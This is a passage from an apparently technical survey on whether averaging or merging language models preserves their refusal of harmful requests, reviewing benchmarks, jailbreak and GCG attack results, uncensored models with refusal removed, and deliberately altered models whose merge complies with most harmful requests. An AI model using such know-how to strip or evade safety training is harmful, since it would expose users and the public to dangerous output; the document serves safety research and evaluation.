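Developers already average replicas that differ only in their seed, but they usually report abilities other than refusal. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes averages of models from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which they learn from example conversations. The replicas' safety training included several sets of refusal examples. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the best average scored 60.2 overall, compared with 59.9 for the default seed. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 72.5 and 71.8. The best single run was about as good as the best average, so the developers used single runs. The comparison gives only one overall score per model, so readers can't tell whether the averages refused the same requests as the models they combined.

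Other developers average before most of the safety training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes three runs trained from one pretrained checkpoint with different data orders and learning rates, then averaged equally. The average scored higher than each run on a mathematics test and became the starting point for post-training. The model learns to refuse after the averaging, so the averaging cannot undo it. *Command A* (2025) recommends merging the final checkpoints of equivalent runs with different seeds to reduce overfitting and make a model more robust, but that is a claim about general quality.

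The closest comparison of individual decisions comes from Khan and colleagues, who used a small multiple-choice model that does not write text or refuse requests. On 1,065 test questions, two replicas differed on 8.3% of decisions. Their equal-weight average differed from one replica on 4.2% and from the other on 4.7%.

By these numbers, the average departed from the replicas' shared answer on at most three of the 977 questions on which they agreed. In whole questions, the replicas disagreed with each other on 88, and the average disagreed with one replica on 45 and with the other on 50, for a total of 95 disagreements. The average must differ from at least one replica on each of the 88 disputed questions, which accounts for 88 of the 95. Each question on which the average departs from a shared answer adds two disagreements, so the remaining seven allow at most three such questions.

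The same calculation for all six pairs among four replicas gives an average of at most about 0.5% of decisions, so averaging almost never overturned a decision that both replicas shared in this model. If refusal behaved the same way, averaging would preserve nearly all shared refusals. But Khan and colleagues' model chooses from a few listed options, and its test questions resemble its training data, unlike jailbreaks.

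Chang and colleagues have already produced most of the material for a test on refusal. They published the weights of at least two safety-trained copies of each of 75 pretrained models, and the verdicts for every prompt. Their prompts include 1,240 plain harmful requests, 1,774 harmless ones, and the jailbreaks. The test would still require averaging the copies of each model, sampling new answers, and judging them, preferably with a judge that misses fewer refusals. If two copies both refused the same 1,000 plain harmful requests and their average refused them all, the upper limit on the averaged model's failure rate for such requests would be 0.3%.

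### The design of SkillSafe-Bench

The largest relevant experiment is SkillSafe-Bench, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026. They used two fine-tuned versions of each of three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3). They trained the first version on mathematics problems with LoRA, a method that learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The second was a public "uncensored" model whose maker had edited the weights to remove refusal.

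They merged each of three chat models with each of its two fine-tuned versions, using four methods (linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES) and five values of the coefficient λ from 0.2 to 1. This produced 120 merged models. They gave every model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public list covering subjects such as weapons, cybercrime, harassment and copyright.

Two other language models judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if both rated the answer harmful. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand, and this rule matched their labels on 84 of them.

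With only one task vector, task arithmetic averages the chat model θ₀ and the fine-tuned version θ₁ for every λ from 0 to 1:

θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁.

At λ = 0.2, for example, the merged model is 80% chat model and 20% fine-tuned version, and at λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned version. The experiment therefore includes results for both source models as well as their mixtures.

The number of true averages is much smaller than 120. TIES and DARE-TIES do not produce averages, and by Ma and colleagues' formula, linear averaging and task arithmetic give the same model when there is only one task vector. Also excluding the cases at λ = 1 leaves 12 different mixtures of a chat model with its mathematics version, four for each chat model.

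The duplicates provide a measure of noise. Linear averaging and task arithmetic should give identical results, but their measured rates differ by up to 2.6 percentage points, or about ten requests. Smaller differences elsewhere in the experiment could therefore also be noise.

### Attack success on fixed requests

The table gives the attack success rates for task arithmetic, in per cent.

| Chat model and added skill | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
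|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama, mathematics | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama, uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

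For Qwen and Llama, every mixture with the mathematics version had a lower attack success rate than the chat model. Each source model refused at least four-fifths of the requests, but none refused all of them. Most of the mixtures were about as safe as the mathematics version, the safer of the two sources. The exception was Qwen at λ = 0.2, whose rate was between those of its sources.

The improvement over the chat models is probably not real. Ma and colleagues traced most of it to copyright requests, such as those for the text of a book. HarmBench normally scores these by checking whether the model reproduced the protected text, but the two judges often called an answer harmful when it contained none. In a subset of 50 requests, 13 of them about copyright, the judges flagged 21% of the copyright answers from the chat models and mathematics merges, while HarmBench's own check flagged none.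 A drop in false alarms about copyright could hide a small rise in harmful answers on other subjects, so the Qwen and Llama results rule out a large loss of refusal but not a small one.

Mistral does not meet the condition that every source model refuses, because it complied with 48.3% of the requests before merging. Its version fine-tuned on mathematics complied with 65.2%, and the merged models' rates were between these two or within one percentage point of the higher one. The rise from 48.3% to 65.2% is far too large to be sampling noise, but it comes from the fine-tuning, since the model at λ = 1 is the fine-tuned version without any merging.

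Averaging undid less of this damage than the chat model's share would suggest. At λ = 0.4, when the mixture was still 60% chat model, the measured rate was 62.0%, compared with 55.1% on a straight line between the two rates. The mixture had already lost most of the refusals that fine-tuning removed. Llama's rate also changed quickly, but in the other direction, falling by almost ten points with only 20% of the mathematics version.

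Other kinds of harmless fine-tuning had smaller effects. When Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with a version trained on programming, the attack success rate was 24%, compared with about 20% for Qwen itself, a difference that could easily be chance. Merging Qwen with a version trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, gave a rate of 28%, which is harder to explain by chance. Chen and colleagues had also found that Qwen's safety basin was narrower in the direction of Alpaca fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues did not report how often the two fine-tuned versions comply on their own, so any rise could come from the fine-tuning or from the merging.

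### A mixture that seemed worse than both sources

On the subset of 50 requests, one result looked like direct evidence that averaging can destroy refusal. Mistral's attack success rate was 50% at λ = 0, 54% at 0.2, 64% at 0.6 and 58% at 1, so the mixture at λ = 0.6 did worse than both the chat model and the mathematics version.

The rates at 0.6 and 1 correspond to 32 and 29 of 50 requests, so the finding depends on three requests. Even if only those three verdicts changed, the McNemar test would give p = 0.25. If other verdicts also changed, in both directions, the evidence would be weaker.

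The full set of 400 requests does not show the same pattern. The mixture at λ = 0.6 complied with 65.0% and the mathematics version with 65.2%, a difference of one request. The highest rate for a true average of the two was 66.5%, for linear averaging at λ = 0.8, which is within the random variation between duplicate models. The apparent peak was probably due to chance in the smaller sample.

The mixture at λ = 0.6 complied with 260 requests and the mathematics version with 261, but some of these requests could be different. Ma and colleagues supply their result files with the paper, so it may be possible to count the requests that both source models refused and the mixture answered.

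### The uncensored versions

The merges with uncensored versions serve as a control, since one of the two source models rarely refuses. For all three chat models, the attack success rate rose with every increase in λ, which confirms that the test can detect a loss of refusal.

The rise was roughly proportional for Qwen but slower for Llama. Averaging 80% uncensored Llama with 20% chat model restored some refusal, with the mixture complying with 38.0% of requests, compared with 53.0% for the uncensored model alone.

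At λ = 0.6, the uncensored Qwen merge scored the same as Qwen itself on GSM8K (a test of mathematical word problems), at 80%, so a general loss of ability does not explain its loss of refusal. The added risk came from the uncensored model, and Ma and colleagues designed a repair method, SubSafe-Merge, to remove that risk.

### Adaptive attacks on the merged models

Ma and colleagues then attacked the models with the adaptive method GCG, using 100 search steps for each of the 50 requests in the subset. The table shows the attack success rate on these requests, in per cent, with and without the attack.

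| Chat model | Test | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 (mathematics version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Fixed requests | 24 | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen | GCG | 48 | 38 | 28 | 36 |
| Llama | Fixed requests | 20 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama | GCG | 22 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Mistral | Fixed requests | 50 | 54 | 64 | 58 |
| Mistral | GCG | 50 | 58 | 54 | 56 |

The Qwen and Llama mixtures at λ = 0.6 looked about equally safe on the fixed requests, but GCG raised the rate by 18 points for Qwen and only 6 for Llama. A paired test for the Qwen mixture gave p = 0.008, so its increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Extending the search to 500 steps left Llama's rate at 12% and raised Qwen's to 40%.

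Ma and colleagues conclude that tests with fixed requests do not predict how well a merged model resists attack. Whether merging makes a model easier to attack is a separate question, which requires comparing each mixture with its own source models under the same attack. None of the six mixtures in the table had a GCG rate clearly above both of its sources. The largest excess was 2 points, or one request, for Mistral at λ = 0.2. Qwen's weakness was already present in the chat model, which GCG broke more often than any of its mathematics merges.

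GCG can miss weaknesses, so its success rates are not upper limits. Against the Mistral mixture at λ = 0.6, it succeeded on fewer requests than the plain wording did. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried six publicly known jailbreak templates and scored the answer that looked least like a refusal. The templates succeeded on 66–76% of requests to the Qwen mathematics merges and 22–24% of requests to the Llama ones. They also succeeded on 76% of requests to the unmerged Qwen model, so here too the merges inherited the weakness.

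The comparison also covered three other chat models, each merged with a mathematics version at λ = 0.6. All figures are percentages.

| Chat model | Fixed requests, before and after merging | Templates, before and after | GCG, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 → 14 | 54 → 70 | 20 → 10 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 → 14 | 16 → 14 | 28 → 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 → 2 | 64 → 60 | 0 → 4 |

Gemma is the clearest example of inherited weakness. It refused almost every plain request before and after merging, and the templates got past its refusals about as often in both cases. Someone who tested only the merged model might blame the merge for a weakness that Gemma already had.

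Qwen2.5-14B is the only one of these models for which merging might have added a substantial weakness. Its template rate rose from 27 to 35 out of 50 requests. The McNemar test would give p = 0.008 if all the changes were new failures, but p = 0.08 if there were 12 new failures and 4 repairs. The GCG rate fell, and there are no results for the mathematics version alone. The rise in the template rate could therefore be due to chance, the fine-tuning or the merging.

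Merging a model with an uncensored version can weaken it. For Phi-4-mini, merging raised the template rate from 16% to 72%. By the same comparison between a merge and its sources, this increase comes from the uncensored model rather than from averaging itself.

### Merges of separately trained chat models

SkillSafe-Bench mixes a chat model with its own descendants, which inherited their refusal from it. A harder test is to merge two chat models that learned to refuse in separate training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, as a baseline for another experiment. In each of three model families, they merged two chat models that different developers trained from the same pretrained model. The table gives the percentage of 520 AdvBench requests that each model answered harmfully.

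| Family | First model | Second model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 25.0 | 21.9 | 24.0 |

In all three families, the merged model's refusal rate stayed close to those of its sources. This is encouraging because separate developers used different data and methods, so their models could have learned different ways to refuse.

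Overall rates can also hide requests that the merged model answers but both source models refuse. The Llama 3 result must include at least one, because the source models complied with 5 and 10 requests, or at most 15 different ones, while the merged model complied with 16. Random sampling could easily account for one such request, and without repeated answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether averaging caused it.

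The merges used task arithmetic, so they are averages only for some values of the coefficients. When Li and colleagues did not specify the coefficients, they searched for those that produced the most harmful answers. If they also did this for the baseline merges, ordinary coefficients might give even lower rates of harmful answers.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a control measurement in which ten pairwise merges of Llama-2 fine-tunes had an attack success rate of 0.0 on plain AdvBench requests.

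Ma and colleagues produced another matched pair by accident when they merged Qwen with a model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals but barely succeeded. On its own, this model complied with 21% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 19.5% for Qwen. Ma and colleagues report that the merge did not weaken refusal, and the merged model's GCG rate was 28%, below Qwen's 48%. They warn against treating such a drop as a gain in safety, since the same attack can fail on a changed model for reasons that have little to do with its refusals.

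### Deliberately built failures and their frequency

Li and colleagues' main result is that someone can deliberately alter models so that each refuses most harmful requests but their merge complies with most of them. The altered models complied with about 23–26% of the AdvBench requests, and their merges complied with 72–85%. In two of the three families, the altered models were much less safe than the originals, though still far safer than the merges.

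This rules out a general guarantee that a merged model is at least as safe as its least safe source. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) assumes such a guarantee when it describes mixtures of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version as inherently at least as safe as the pretrained model. Its measurements of toxic text and hazardous knowledge are broadly consistent with this for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. But results from two models don't show that averaging preserves safety in general, so each new mixture still needs to be tested.

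These examples do not show how common such failures are. Li and colleagues chose weights specifically to make the merge fail, which ordinary training does not do. When they merged the unaltered models as a baseline, the merged models stayed close to their sources.

Estimating how often merges lose their refusals requires testing many merges of ordinarily trained models, not just testing a few merges on many prompts. If ten independent merges all kept their refusals, up to 26% of merges of that kind could still lose them, at 95% confidence. Merges that share source models give less information, because they may succeed for the same reason. Chang and colleagues' 75 pretrained models would provide 75 pairs with no model in common. If the merges of all 75 pairs kept their refusals, the upper limit would fall to about 4% for one-billion-parameter models with that safety training.

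## Merging experiments in which the source models differ in safety

Replicas are rarely equal on a safety property. In Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, changing only the random seed shifted compliance with harmful requests by up to 26 percentage points. Merging models that differ in safety shows whether the averaged model's safety falls between that of its sources, close to one of them, or outside their range.

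There is no reason to expect the merged model's refusal rate to be exactly halfway between those of its sources, because a refusal rate counts refused prompts regardless of their margins. Suppose a positive margin means refusal, margins change linearly with the weights, and on half of the prompts the safer model has a margin of 3 and the other model −1. Their equal average has a margin of 1 on those prompts and refuses them all. If the margins are 1 and −3 instead, the average has a margin of −1 and complies with them all. The source models have the same refusal rates in both cases.

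### Chat models merged with specialists

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were general chat models with safety training. The other three specialized in biology (OpenBioLLM), science and mathematics (MAmmoTH), and mathematics alone (WizardMath). Each source model and merged model answered 1,733 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. A judge model, LLaMA-Guard-2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

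The experiments used several methods to choose the merging weights. A grid search tried fixed combinations and kept the one with the best accuracy in the specialist field. An evolutionary search sampled weights at random, kept those that best reproduced example answers from that field, and then sampled new weights close to them. LM-Cocktail gave more weight to models that predicted the example answers better. Its weights are positive and sum to 1, so the merged model is a weighted average of the source models.

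The table gives the percentage of safe answers when only specialist skill determined the weights.

| Source models | TIES, grid search | TIES, evolutionary search | LM-Cocktail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (97.9), OpenBioLLM (48.3) | 89.3 | 79.8 | 92.6 |
| Mistral (91.5), MAmmoTH (64.8) | 72.7 | 61.6 | 72.5 |
| Mistral (91.6), WizardMath (80.0), MAmmoTH (65.0) | 76.5 | 49.1 | 62.3 |

All three merges of Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM scored between the two source models on safety and above their midpoint of 73.1%. Adding safety examples to the evolutionary search raised the resulting merge's score from 79.8% to 96.0%. The merges of Mistral and MAmmoTH scored below their midpoint, and one was slightly less safe than MAmmoTH. With three sources, TIES with evolutionary search and LM-Cocktail each produced a model less safe than any of its sources.

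### Merges less safe than every source

All three source models in the last row answered at least 65% of the prompts safely, but their weighted average answered only 62.3% safely. If the measurements are right, the set of models that pass a 65% threshold on these prompts is not convex.

The LM-Cocktail result is 2.7 points below MAmmoTH's, or about 47 prompts. A paired test would find this significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 575 verdicts differed between the two models. That is plausible for related models, but the number cannot be determined from the published rates. The TIES merge fell short by about 276 prompts, which is far too many to be explained by chance, but TIES results are only indirect evidence about averages.

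Neither result shows that merging destroyed refusals that all the sources shared. The sources gave unsafe answers to 8.4%, 20.0% and 35.0% of the prompts. If they failed on entirely different prompts, only 36.6% of the prompts would have safe answers from all three, and even the TIES merge answered a larger share safely. If the safer models failed only where MAmmoTH also failed, 65% would have safe answers from all three, and the TIES merge must have lost at least 15.9 percentage points of those. The true overlap is probably between these extremes.

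Hammoud and colleagues also tested a public seven-model merge that users had downloaded more than 3,000 times. The source models answered between 61.8% and 93.0% of the prompts safely, while the merge answered 53.0% safely. Its maker had used DARE, so this too is indirect evidence about averaging, but it shows that a merge can be less safe than all of its sources without anyone intending it.

The choice of merging weights explains much of the worst result. With weights set by a grid search, TIES merged the same three sources into a model that was 76.5% safe. The evolutionary search apparently found a worse mixture overall, since its merge was also less accurate than the grid-search merge on both reasoning tests (56.2% against 59.2% and 73.2% against 74.8%).

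The source models also differ more than replicas normally would. Their developers used different data and methods, and Hammoud and colleagues describe the choice of base model for the task vectors as arbitrary. A task vector may therefore include differences unrelated to the specialist's training.

Hammoud and colleagues also relied on a single judge, LLaMA-Guard-2, and counted every answer it marked safe as a refusal, though an answer can be safe without being a refusal. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) reports that a pretrained Llama-3-8B with no safety training scored 70.9% safe on BeaverTails prompts with the next version of that judge, but only 22.6% on a set of red-team prompts with a different judge.

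Ma and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with the team's own labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The newer Llama Guard 3 scored 0.42 and the HarmBench classifier scored 0.78. These figures do not apply directly to LLaMA-Guard-2, but they are a reason to distrust small differences measured by only one judge.

### A closer match to replicas

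Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, ran an experiment with fewer of these problems. They used direct preference optimisation to train five copies each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, updating the whole network. Each of a model's five copies trained on different preference data, such as data about helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. They measured safety on Salad-Bench.

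| Chat model | Five sources | Mean of sources | Weight average | TIES | DELLA-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 89.8–92.4 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 88.0 |
| Mistral | 74.8–85.4 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 82.0 |

Both plain averages scored between their sources on safety, slightly above the mean. In the Llama-3 experiment, TIES and its variant DELLA-TIES, which drops some entries at random, scored slightly below the least safe source. DELLA-TIES also scored 70.0 on OR-Bench, a test of needless refusal (higher is better), while the best source scored 58.9. It apparently refused both harmful and harmless requests less often.

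This experiment is the best evidence here about replicas that differ in safety, because the copies share a starting point and training method. It covers only one plain average for each chat model, and a merged model whose safety score falls between those of its sources may still have lost some refusals that the sources shared.

### How close an average lands to the safer source

When the source models differ widely in safety, the merged model's safety is often closer to that of the safer source. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* describes merges of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama-3-8B specialised in medicine. On red-team prompts, the Instruct model gave 98.8% safe answers and the medical model 29.7%. A SLERP merge with 70% of the weight on the medical model still gave 79.4% safe answers, whereas linear interpolation between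 the two rates would predict 50.5%.

*BYOL* (2026) reports a similar result for toxicity and social bias in a merge of an instruction-tuned Gemma-3 with a version specialised in Chichewa, a Bantu language. The Chichewa model was less safe and had 60% of the weight, but the merged model scored close to the original Gemma-3.

Margins could explain both results. Neither specialist had been deliberately trained to comply with harmful requests, so their margins may have been only slightly negative, and even a small share of the chat model could restore refusal. The maker of the uncensored Qwen model in Ma and colleagues' experiment had deliberately removed refusal, and that model weakened the safety of its merges roughly in proportion to its weight in them. Nobody measured the margins in these experiments, so this explanation is untested.

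A harmful behaviour can fade in the same way. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied models trained to give bad medical or financial advice. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters, which are small trained corrections to a model's weights, and scaled each partner's adapter to the same size in every part of the network.

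When both adapters caused emergent misalignment, their averages kept 83–96% of the misalignment expected from the two sources. When one adapter was harmless, an equal average kept only about 1% of the other's misalignment. Misalignment fell more than proportionally as the harmless adapter's weight increased. With 40% of the weight on the harmless adapter, a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 10% of its general misalignment.

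The same mixture kept 37% of the bad medical advice itself. Across four models and seven mixing weights, the trained behaviour persisted significantly more than the general misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the reverse never happened. An averaged model can therefore pass a general safety test and still give harmful answers in one field.

Zhou and Rodolà tested only adapters, which leave the rest of the network unchanged, and they measured misaligned advice instead of refusal.

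### A refusal model averaged with a harm-grading model

Source models can also differ in which safety skills they have learned. Choudhary and colleagues merged their refusal model, a version of Gemma-3-1B-IT trained to resist jailbreaks, with a version trained to grade the harm of medical prompts on a four-level scale. Such a grader could help a system treat mildly risky questions differently from dangerous ones. All figures in the table are percentages.

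| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harm levels graded correctly | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 28.7 | 0.3 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 0.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 88.0 | 0.8 | 73.8 |
| Equal average | 81.1 | 12.7 | 81.0 |

The averaged model kept most of the refusal behavior and answered more harmless requests than the refusal model did, but it lost most of the ability to grade harm. Its accuracy of 12.7% is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four levels, so it probably often gave no valid grade.

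Refusal dropped by seven points, so someone who tested only refusal might have called the merge a success. But the merge would not have preserved a safety property that included both refusal and grading. The loss of grading does not contradict any guarantee about shared properties, because only one source could grade, and other experiments had already found that averaging tends to destroy unshared knowledge. It is surprising that refusal survived, since only one source refused jailbreaks reliably.

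### The effect of update size

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the two updates. The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. In every layer, the refusal task vector was 4 to 5 times as long as the grading one. The cosine similarity between the two task vectors was 0.011, so they were almost at right angles and did not cancel each other out.

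In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) calculate how the relative lengths of two task vectors affect the direction of their merge. If the vectors are at right angles and the shorter is δ times as long as the longer, their sum, and therefore their average, has a cosine of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the longer vector and δ/√(1 + δ²) with the shorter. If the refusal vector is 4.5 times as long as the other, the cosines are 0.98 and 0.22, so the average points almost entirely in the refusal direction.

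An equal average contains exactly half of each task vector, whatever their lengths, so the direction is only part of the explanation. Size matters if the two updates compete to determine the same output. Suppose that on a harmful medical prompt, the grading update adds 2 to the score for giving a grade, and the refusal update adds 9 to the score for refusing. Averaging halves these to 1 and 4.5, so the merged model refuses instead of grading.

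To test the effect of update size, Choudhary and colleagues trained the refusal model again on only 9,000 examples, which made large individual weight changes about 40 times rarer. The new refusal model refused 77.0% of jailbreaks, and an equal-weight average of it and the grading model refused 58.8%. The average kept 76% of the refusal model's rate, compared with 92% in the original experiment, which fits the idea that smaller updates survive averaging less well.

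However, the new average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly, slightly less than before. Choudhary and colleagues take the rerun as evidence that update size is the immediate cause, but update size does not explain the loss of grading under plain averaging. Halving the grading update may be enough to ruin the skill, whatever the other model is. Averaging the grading model with the original Gemma would test this. Zhou and Rodolà's results make this explanation plausible, since misalignment almost disappeared from their equal averages even though the updates were the same size.

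Choudhary and colleagues also point out a confound in the rerun. The new refusal model was weaker on its own, so its average could refuse less because of weaker training instead of a smaller update. They suggest rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging, which would separate the two explanations. One pair of one-billion-parameter models is also limited evidence for a general rule.

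Yoshida and colleagues tested the effect of update size more directly, using image classifiers. They trained models on eight tasks from one starting point and raised the learning rate tenfold for one task at a time. This made that task's vector 5 to 7 times as long and lowered the merged models' accuracy, relative to the separate models, by up to 14%. Replicas trained with the same settings should have updates of similar length, but one trained for longer or at a higher learning rate could dominate the average.

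They found an even larger effect from low confidence. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be less confident in its answers, barely changed the accuracy of the separate models (89.8% instead of 89.9%) but lowered the accuracy of their task-arithmetic merge from 70.4% to 51.0%. If refusal behaves similarly, two sets of replicas with the same refusal rate could produce averaged models with very different refusal rates, because one set refuses with lower confidence.

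One remedy for task vectors of unequal length is to shorten them all to the length of the shortest before averaging, a method that *Task Alignment* (2026) calls NormAvg. Yoshida and colleagues also advise shrinking the longer vector instead of stretching the shorter one. The result is a weighted average that includes the base model. In Choudhary and colleagues' case, a refusal vector 4.5 times as long as the grading vector would leave the refusal model with a weight of 11%, the grading model with 50% and the original Gemma with 39%. Equalising the lengths could therefore remove much of the refusal that had survived.

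### The base model as a safety floor

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) studies mixtures of an instruction-tuned model and the pretrained model it came from. Mixing the two can restore some of the accuracy and calibration that instruction tuning removes. It argues that a mixture brings no new risk because the pretrained model is already public and any mixture is at least as safe as that model, which serves as a "safety floor".

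Li and colleagues had already shown, using deliberately altered models, that the second part does not hold for merges in general. The LM-Cocktail merge of Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH and the public merge of seven models both fell below all of their sources in safety without any such tampering. None of these merges mixed a pretrained model with its own instruction-tuned version, so they leave open whether such mixtures can also fall below both sources in practice.

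The paper's measurements give only partial support. They cover toxicity (higher scores are safer) and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer). The table also shows how often the Gemma mixtures followed instructions.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, toxicity test | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
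| Gemma-3-12B, hazardous knowledge | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instructions followed | 19.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, toxicity test | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hazardous knowledge | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

All nine Qwen mixtures scored below the pretrained model on the toxicity test, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma mixtures scored higher than either source on knowledge of hazardous subjects, by up to 2.4 points. These differences are small, and the Gemma increase may reflect better general knowledge, since seven of the nine Gemma mixtures also beat both sources on a broad knowledge test. But the results do not support the claim that a mixture is inherently at least as safe as the pretrained model.

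The mixtures also scored much closer to the less safe source than the medical merges did. Adding 10% of the pretrained Gemma removed about two-thirds of the improvement that instruction tuning had made on the toxicity test. The Gemma score stayed close to 43.2 over the half of the range nearest the pretrained model, which may reflect a limit of the test itself. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

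The first part of the argument leaves out what the instruction-tuned model adds. With a 90% share of that model, the Gemma mixture followed instructions almost as well as the fully tuned model, while the pretrained model followed few. A mixture that refused as rarely as the pretrained model could therefore be much more useful to someone with a harmful request. It could add risk even if it never fell below the floor. The paper warns that mixing can weaken refusal and calls for thorough safety testing of any mixture before use.

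## Training systems that average replicas repeatedly

Some training systems average replicas many times in a single run, and training continues from each average. In the main experiments of Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, for example, a run on 10 billion tokens included about 190 rounds of averaging. A small loss of refusal in one round might disappear during later training, or losses might add up across rounds.

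### One round of federated averaging and DiLoCo

Federated averaging lets several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each party, called a client, trains a replica, and a server coordinates them. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends the shared weights θ to the clients taking part in the round.
2. Client i trains its replica for H steps on its own data and reaches θᵢ.
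3. It sends back its change, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to θ.
5. The next round starts from the new shared weights.

All the changes start from the same θ, so adding their mean to θ gives exactly the weighted mean of the replicas.

DiLoCo follows the same steps except the fourth, where it treats the mean change as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser, the outer optimiser. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, an outer optimiser with momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

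Momentum can move the shared weights past those of the replicas. Suppose, for example, that two replicas train a single weight, and in every round local training adds 2 to it in one replica and 6 in the other. Each outer step is 0.7 times the mean change plus 0.9 times the previous outer step. This rule is slightly simpler than the Nesterov momentum that DiLoCo uses.

| Round | Shared weight at the start | Replicas after local training | Their mean | Shared weight after the outer step |
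|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 and 16 | 14 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 14.8 and 18.8 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 20.1 and 24.1 | 22.1 | 25.7 |

In the third round the shared weight moves beyond both replicas' values, so the guarantee for convex sets no longer covers it. If the changes stayed constant, the outer step would approach 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 times the mean change. In practice the changes vary, and local training can counteract an overshoot. Lower momentum also reduces the effect. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) reports that DiLoCo worked better in its setting with a momentum of 0.3, which lowers the multiple from 7 to 1.

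### Averaging with a few partners

DiLoCo still needs all replicas to take part in a common average. NoLoCo replaces this with random pairs. Each replica stores a set of "slow" weights, trains a copy of them for 50 steps, and then exchanges information with one partner. Its slow weights then move by the sum of three terms:

- a fraction of its previous outer step;
- the pair's mean change, multiplied by an outer learning rate;
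- a pull towards the mean of the pair's slow weights.

For example, suppose two replicas have slow weights of 10 and 14, and their changes from local training are +2 and +4. With an outer learning rate of 0.7, a pull of one half and no momentum, the replicas move to 13.1 and 15.1. Both receive the same mean change, so only the pull brings them closer, halving the gap from 4 to 2. The replicas never become identical, and each continues training from its own weights.

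GASLoC, the gossip method of Cagnasso and colleagues, also combines random partners with an outer optimiser. A replica with a slow connection can do less local training so that the others don't have to wait. In one test, the slow replica took a single local step per round while the others took 30, yet its weights counted equally in the averages. If the slow replica were the only one with refusal examples in its data, the others would learn little from those examples.

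Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues split each synchronisation into two parts. One part averages the replicas' earlier weights in the background while local training continues. The other averages their latest changes, usually between random pairs of replicas, and pauses training until it finishes.

### Averages of parts of a model

Some systems reduce network traffic by averaging only part of the model at a time. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the weights into 24 fragments and synchronises a different one at every step, so each fragment is synchronised once every 24 steps. Each replica therefore holds a mixture of freshly averaged fragments and fragments it has trained separately since they were last averaged.

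The guarantee for convex sets does not cover such mixtures. Suppose a model refuses a prompt if a + b is at least 1, where a and b are weights in different fragments. The safe set is then convex, so full averaging would preserve refusal.

| Stage | Replica 1 | Replica 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | (1, 0), refuses | (0, 1), refuses |
| After averaging a | (0.5, 0), complies | (0.5, 1), refuses |
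| After averaging b as well | (0.5, 0.5), refuses | (0.5, 0.5), refuses |

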